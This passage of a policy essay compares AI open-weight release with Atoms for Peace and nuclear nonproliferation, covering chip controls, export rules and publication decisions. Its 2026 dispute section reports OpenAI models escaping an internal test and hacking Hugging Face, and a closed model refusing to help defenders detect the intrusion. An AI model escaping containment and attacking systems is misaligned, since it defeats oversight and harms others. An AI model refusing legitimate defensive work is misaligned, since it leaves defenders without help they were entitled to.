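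This approach lets people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become agree on what to do if a particular danger appears. In effect, they negotiate a threshold for each capability, much like the weapons-grade line for nuclear material. But the approach depends on tests that detect the capability when it is present, so the verification problem remains. Competitors also have a reason to set the thresholds too high. Developers have to test open-weight models before release, because they cannot add safeguards to copies that others have already downloaded.

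### The IAEA as a warning

Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, thought the nuclear model had already failed. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders had called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Watson replied that if the alarm about AI was justified and governments relied on an IAEA-style solution, "then we're already doomed". His argument is strongest against people who fear extinction, because the world has survived several failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons but might not survive one failure to control a superintelligent system.

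The agency's record gives his view some support. Inspectors learned only in the 1990s that Iraq had run a covert weapons program and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. India's bomb is weaker evidence, because the IAEA did not inspect CIRUS or the reprocessing plant. That case better illustrates what can happen when countries supply equipment without inspections.

Robichaud's essay can serve as a reply to Watson. He agrees that the early rules were weak and that nuclear trade under Atoms for Peace helped other countries develop their capabilities faster. But governments tightened the rules after each shock. After India's test in 1974, suppliers agreed on a list of exports that required safeguards and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. After the discoveries of the 1990s, the IAEA drew up an agreement giving inspectors wider access, which 140 states have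 accepted. Since 1974, only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons, and South Africa later gave them up.

That took about three decades, and there may be less time with AI. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, also urges readers to consider the model's limits, and Hatz finds that most academic analyses of the model do so. Some critics reject the nuclear comparison more broadly, including Horowitz and Kahn in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* and, more recently, Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

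Watson's argument about inspection does not settle what anyone should publish. A reader who expects inspections to fail could conclude that developers should keep dangerous models secret, or that such models will spread whatever developers do.

### Open weights with controls on chips

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, uses nuclear institutions to defend a conditional form of openness. Gomes argues that restricting open weights can make AI less safe if governments offer no supervised alternative. The paper appeared in April 2026, three months before the open letter reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models* (Combs, 2026).

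Gomes starts from the fact that most countries cannot train advanced models. Research he cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics processors that AI uses. Open weights let everyone else run and adapt a model on their own machines. Gomes expects that if governments cut off that access, people will turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, where officials would see less of what they do.

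Gomes's evidence shows that people evade restrictions. One network smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. But neither example involves a ban on open weights or shows that evasion cancels out the benefits of a restriction. He accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities.

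He is more persuasive on the removal of safeguards. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that further training on as few as ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, could undo a model's safety training. They used OpenAI's own service for customizing a closed model, so keeping weights secret does not by itself prevent this. The company running such a service can still screen customers' training data or shut the service down, which is impossible once people have their own copies of the model.

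Gomes would apply the controls to AI chips. New chips would keep signed records of large training runs and report periodically to an overseer. An international body modeled on the IAEA would review the records, investigate anomalies and refer serious violations to member governments. He also draws on the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers access to peaceful nuclear technology in return for safeguards. He never mentions Atoms for Peace, although both the IAEA and the treaty's bargain grew out of it.

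One of Gomes's proposed rules would tie each of the most capable models to approved installations, so that nobody could copy it without permission. Such a model would not be open-weight in the usual sense, because people could not download it and run it wherever they liked. In practice Gomes defends openness for weaker models and control for the strongest, and O'Keefe's plan could lead to much the same division.

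Sweden would have been a useful example for him, since the American offer of safeguarded reactors may have worked better there than a refusal would have. But the United States kept some influence after the sale because Sweden needed a continuing supply of fuel, whereas someone who has downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer.

### Arguments from wartime secrecy

Other writers use nuclear history to argue about secrecy itself, but their evidence comes from the 1940s, so it cannot show what Atoms for Peace did. Science writer Ashutosh Jogalekar and Charles Oppenheimer, a grandson of Los Alamos director J. Robert Oppenheimer, have used this history to argue for opening up AI.

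The philosopher Toby Ord studied leaks from the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb program. As Hatz summarizes his argument, Soviet spies got past even the security at Los Alamos, so an AI project with similar protection should expect its main ideas to leak and its rivals to stay close behind. He concludes that researchers should not put off safety work until just before they build powerful AI, because they may have very little time left. This is a reason not to rely on secrecy, but it is not a reason to publish, because a poorer country without spies could still learn a lot from a published paper. The Soviet Union had spies inside the project and the resources to use what they stole.

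Zaidi and Dafoe studied attempts between 1944 and 1951 to put atomic energy under international control. They count excessive secrecy among the reasons support for the American plan of 1946 eroded, along with Cold War tensions, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty. According to Hatz, they warn that secrecy around AI can damage an organization's internal deliberation and the trust that cooperation requires. A government could heed that warning by being more open about its plans and risk assessments, without publishing a reactor's engineering details or a model's weights.

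## How releasing AI models and research compares with releasing reactor science

In 1955, someone with a reactor's engineering details still had to find money, uranium and engineers to build it, and by Knapp's estimate a plutonium-producing reactor alone cost at least $10 million. A model's weights, by contrast, are the finished product. The developer has already paid for the training, so anyone who downloads the weights needs only hardware to run them.

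Published AI research is closer to the reactor paper. A description of a new training method helps people who already have chips, data and experienced staff, and does little for anyone else. Open weights usually don't come with everything such a paper might explain, so people can use and modify the models without learning how to make the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by an organization that favors openness, looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for.

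Open weights provide more capability for some tasks than for others. A model can find and exploit software flaws by itself, so for hacking, open weights resemble supplied equipment. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. For that purpose, open weights are more like the courses Argonne gave foreign engineers, although Argonne chose its students and anyone can download open weights.

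The table compares both kinds of AI release with the papers and shipments of the 1950s.

| | Reactor papers | Reactors and fuel | AI research papers | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the recipient gets | Knowledge | Working equipment | Knowledge | A working model |
| What the recipient still needs | Money, uranium, a plant, engineers | Operators and more fuel | Chips, data, engineers | Hardware to run it |
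| Who can use it | Industrialized countries | Countries the supplier chooses | Well-funded developers | Companies, governments and, for smaller models, individuals |
| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing | Up to millions of dollars | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Conditions on use | None | Promises, sometimes inspections | None | License terms that are hard to enforce |
| What the supplier can withdraw | Nothing | Future fuel and parts | Nothing | Nothing |

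An open-weight model can be put to use directly, like supplied equipment, and copied widely, like a published paper. Nothing the United States released under Atoms for Peace had both properties. Gibbons quotes two experts who similarly say that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a capability that people can use and improve.

### Fissile material and chips

In a 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn argue that nuclear export controls were possible because every bomb needs fissile material, and that AI has no equivalent. They describe the nonproliferation system as an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere.

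They accept that chips come closest, because a few companies dominate their design and production, but they doubt that chips are scarce enough. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China. Chinese companies may eventually make equivalents, and export controls give them a reason to try. Better algorithms reduce the computing a developer needs. If open models slightly behind the leaders are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, governments also have less need to stockpile restricted chips.

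Nuclear materials were harder to control than this contrast suggests, as Israel's supplies of heavy water and uranium show. But a country without fissile material could not make a bomb, no matter how much published research its scientists had read.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argues that chips are a partial substitute. In a July 2026 statement on Anthropic's website, he says that China can produce only a limited number of advanced chips. Since more powerful models take more computing to train, he thinks China cannot build better models than the United States without American chips. He wants Washington to stop selling them to China and to crack down on smuggling. Horowitz and Kahn agree that controls can buy time before competitors catch up, but they object to the idea that controls could stop AI from spreading altogether.

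Developers need far more chips to train a model than users need to run it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, is still far too large for a personal computer's memory. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz, and storing them takes about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Smaller models need much less. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model for a single server scored ten points below the leader on a general capability index, and the best for a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. Chip controls can therefore restrict who trains the next powerful model, but they have much less effect on who runs a published one.

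### Conditions and recall

American conditions on nuclear supplies worked better in Taiwan, which still depended on Washington, than in India. The developer of an open-weight model has no later deliveries to withhold, and Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open weights have "no undo button". License conditions are difficult to enforce. The same paper gives the example of Meta's models, which people allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the license prohibited it.

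AI models and research are also harder to monitor than nuclear equipment. Large movements of reactors, fuel and centrifuges across borders are relatively easy to notice (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Export controls have historically worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods, according to Sherman's *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (2026).

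American rules have stopped controlling information once it is published. In January 2025 the Commerce Department placed export controls on the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The rule exempted published weights, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The analyst Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that the Trump administration has not enforced those controls.

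The government has more power over a hosted model, which customers use by sending requests to the developer's systems. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide until 1 July (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No government could have cut off access to Kimi K3 this way, because Moonshot does not control the copies that others have downloaded.

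Khawam, writing in Lawfare, argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". Chips are an obvious candidate, and cloud companies may be another, since many organizations that want to use a model as large as Kimi K3 will have to rent the hardware. Dellinger (2026) reports in *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* that the Trump administration considered an order that would hold American companies responsible for the risks of hosting Chinese models. Such an order would mostly affect law-abiding customers. Amodei objects to a ban on Chinese models for the same reason, since the people who would use one for an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

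### What a release adds when rivals also publish

In 1954 American officials expected the Soviet Union to offer other countries nuclear help, which weakened the case for withholding American help. Chinese open-weight models now similarly weaken the case for American restraint in releasing AI models and research. How much they weaken it depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long ago the best closed model reached the best open model's current score. Between January and May 2026 this lag averaged four months, slightly longer than in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The latest measurement, of 16 October 2026, covers only cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts that lag at six to seven months,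 with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open model. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the British government's AI institute had earlier found a cyber lag of four to seven months. These comparisons leave out any stronger models that companies keep for internal use.

On these figures, an American company that publishes a model no better than Kimi K3 adds little to what attackers can already download. Publishing the best closed model would give them something new, but perhaps only four to seven months early. France probably brought forward the publication of plutonium chemistry by a year or two. But a few months can matter more in AI. Horowitz and Kahn point out that even a crude, old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Software companies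 could also use those months to fix flaws before attackers have the same tools.

The lag may depend on how well American companies protect their closed models. Amodei attributes part of China's progress to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, doubted that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance. If Amodei is right, stopping large-scale distillation would lengthen the lag, and publishing an American frontier model would then make more difference.

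A rival publisher also matters more than a rival reactor supplier did. Each reactor the Soviet Union supplied went to one country, but published weights are available to everyone at once, so American restraint achieves little unless Chinese developers show it too. Ball was surprised that the Chinese government still allowed companies to release such capable models. He thought the companies published them because few people would pay for models that were behind the best, which suggests they might stop if they took the lead.

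Governments in the 1950s also used nuclear aid to gain influence. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China's releases follow a similar strategy of giving away the weights, selling the products and services around them, and profiting from the resulting dependence. The weights alone create less dependence than a reactor that needs imported fuel, but Chinese models are popular. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were open, and Chinese companies had built seven of the eight. Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

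### The 2026 dispute over open weights

Two events in July 2026 made these questions a public dispute. Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models, and some officials in Washington suggested restricting Chinese models. Days later, news broke that OpenAI models had escaped from an internal test and hacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. On 24 July, many companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, published Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed later. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout.

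The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that bans are the wrong response. Open models let small companies and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, and let customers avoid depending on a single provider. Outside researchers can study a model's behavior, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar ability. The signatories also warn that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

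Brookings published a similar case for openness, arguing that policies that hold back American open-weight developers are the greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI. Most of the letter's critics oppose a ban too. Tech Policy Press published an argument that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In 2025, Özcan and her co-authors proposed that developers open their models in stages, as they show each step is safe. By September 2026, according to Mozilla, Washington had considered a ban and decided against it.

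Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the signatories sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. These interests are a reason to look at the evidence, which is still limited.

The attack on Hugging Face is the best example of open weights helping defenders. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that the company said it detected the intrusion only with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, after a closed model had refused to assist. Restrictions on closed models can therefore hinder defenders, but open weights may not be the only solution, since a closed developer could give trusted security teams a less restricted version. The attack is also a problem for supporters of secrecy, because it came from models that OpenAI had not published.

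Evidence of misuse is limited too. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. They warned against treating this as proof of safety, because a model could pass a dangerous threshold before anyone noticed. They also cited a study which found that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it, and that standard tests often miss the change. They were writing a year before Kimi K3, and downloadable models have become much more capable since.

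Amodei doubts that broad access will generally favor defenders, and his main example is biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. If that is right, it could be reasonable to openly release a model that is good at cybersecurity but reckless to release one that is equally good at virology.

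In October 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, on the implications for AI sovereignty, roughly a country's ability to control the AI it relies on. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is more concerned with violent and criminal groups. In *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), it announced a project on how such groups might get AI capabilities and whether existing nonproliferation systems could help. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, which UNIDIR published in November 2026, Lopez Conte finds that the risk is growing and policy is lagging behind. Atoms for Peace offers little guidance on such groups, because its conditions applied to governments and a criminal gang could not have built a reactor from the Geneva papers.

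### Deciding which findings to publish

A laboratory that keeps its model weights secret still has to decide whether to publish its discoveries. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe propose comparing how much a publication would help people who want to cause harm with how much it would help people trying to prevent it. The help to attackers depends on whether they would have learned the same thing anyway and whether they can use it. The help to defenders depends on how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

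Publishing a software flaw often favors defenders, because the company responsible can write a fix and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers against assuming the same of their own work. For example, nobody can send out a fix for people's tendency to believe a convincing fake.

The Geneva papers would have done badly on a test of whether publication helps defense more than attack. Few countries could use the chemistry of plutonium separation, which limited the harm, but publishing it gave other countries no defense against a bomb. At most it may have helped inspectors recognize a reprocessing plant. The main benefits were electricity, research and business for American companies, which this test leaves out.

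Shevlane and Dafoe's questions can have different answers within a single field, such as cryptography. Suppose an AI company's model finds an attack on a new kind of encryption that few systems use yet. This favors publication, because attackers would have little to break and designers could repair or abandon the method before it became widespread.

If the model found a weakness in widely used encryption, replacing that encryption would take years because banks, governments and device makers would all have to change their systems. Full publication could help attackers before most defenders had finished switching. Even a complete replacement would not protect messages that someone had already intercepted and stored.

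The case for restriction is weaker because others may make the same discovery, perhaps with a model only a few months behind the company's. The company could withhold the details of the attack while warning the engineers who would have to replace the vulnerable systems. The engineers would need to hurry, since nobody could know how long the attack would stay secret.

The United States kept much of its enrichment technology secret for decades, partly because other countries had to build and test expensive machinery to develop their own. Rediscovering a cryptographic attack can be faster because it may require only a sufficiently capable AI model and the computing time to run it.
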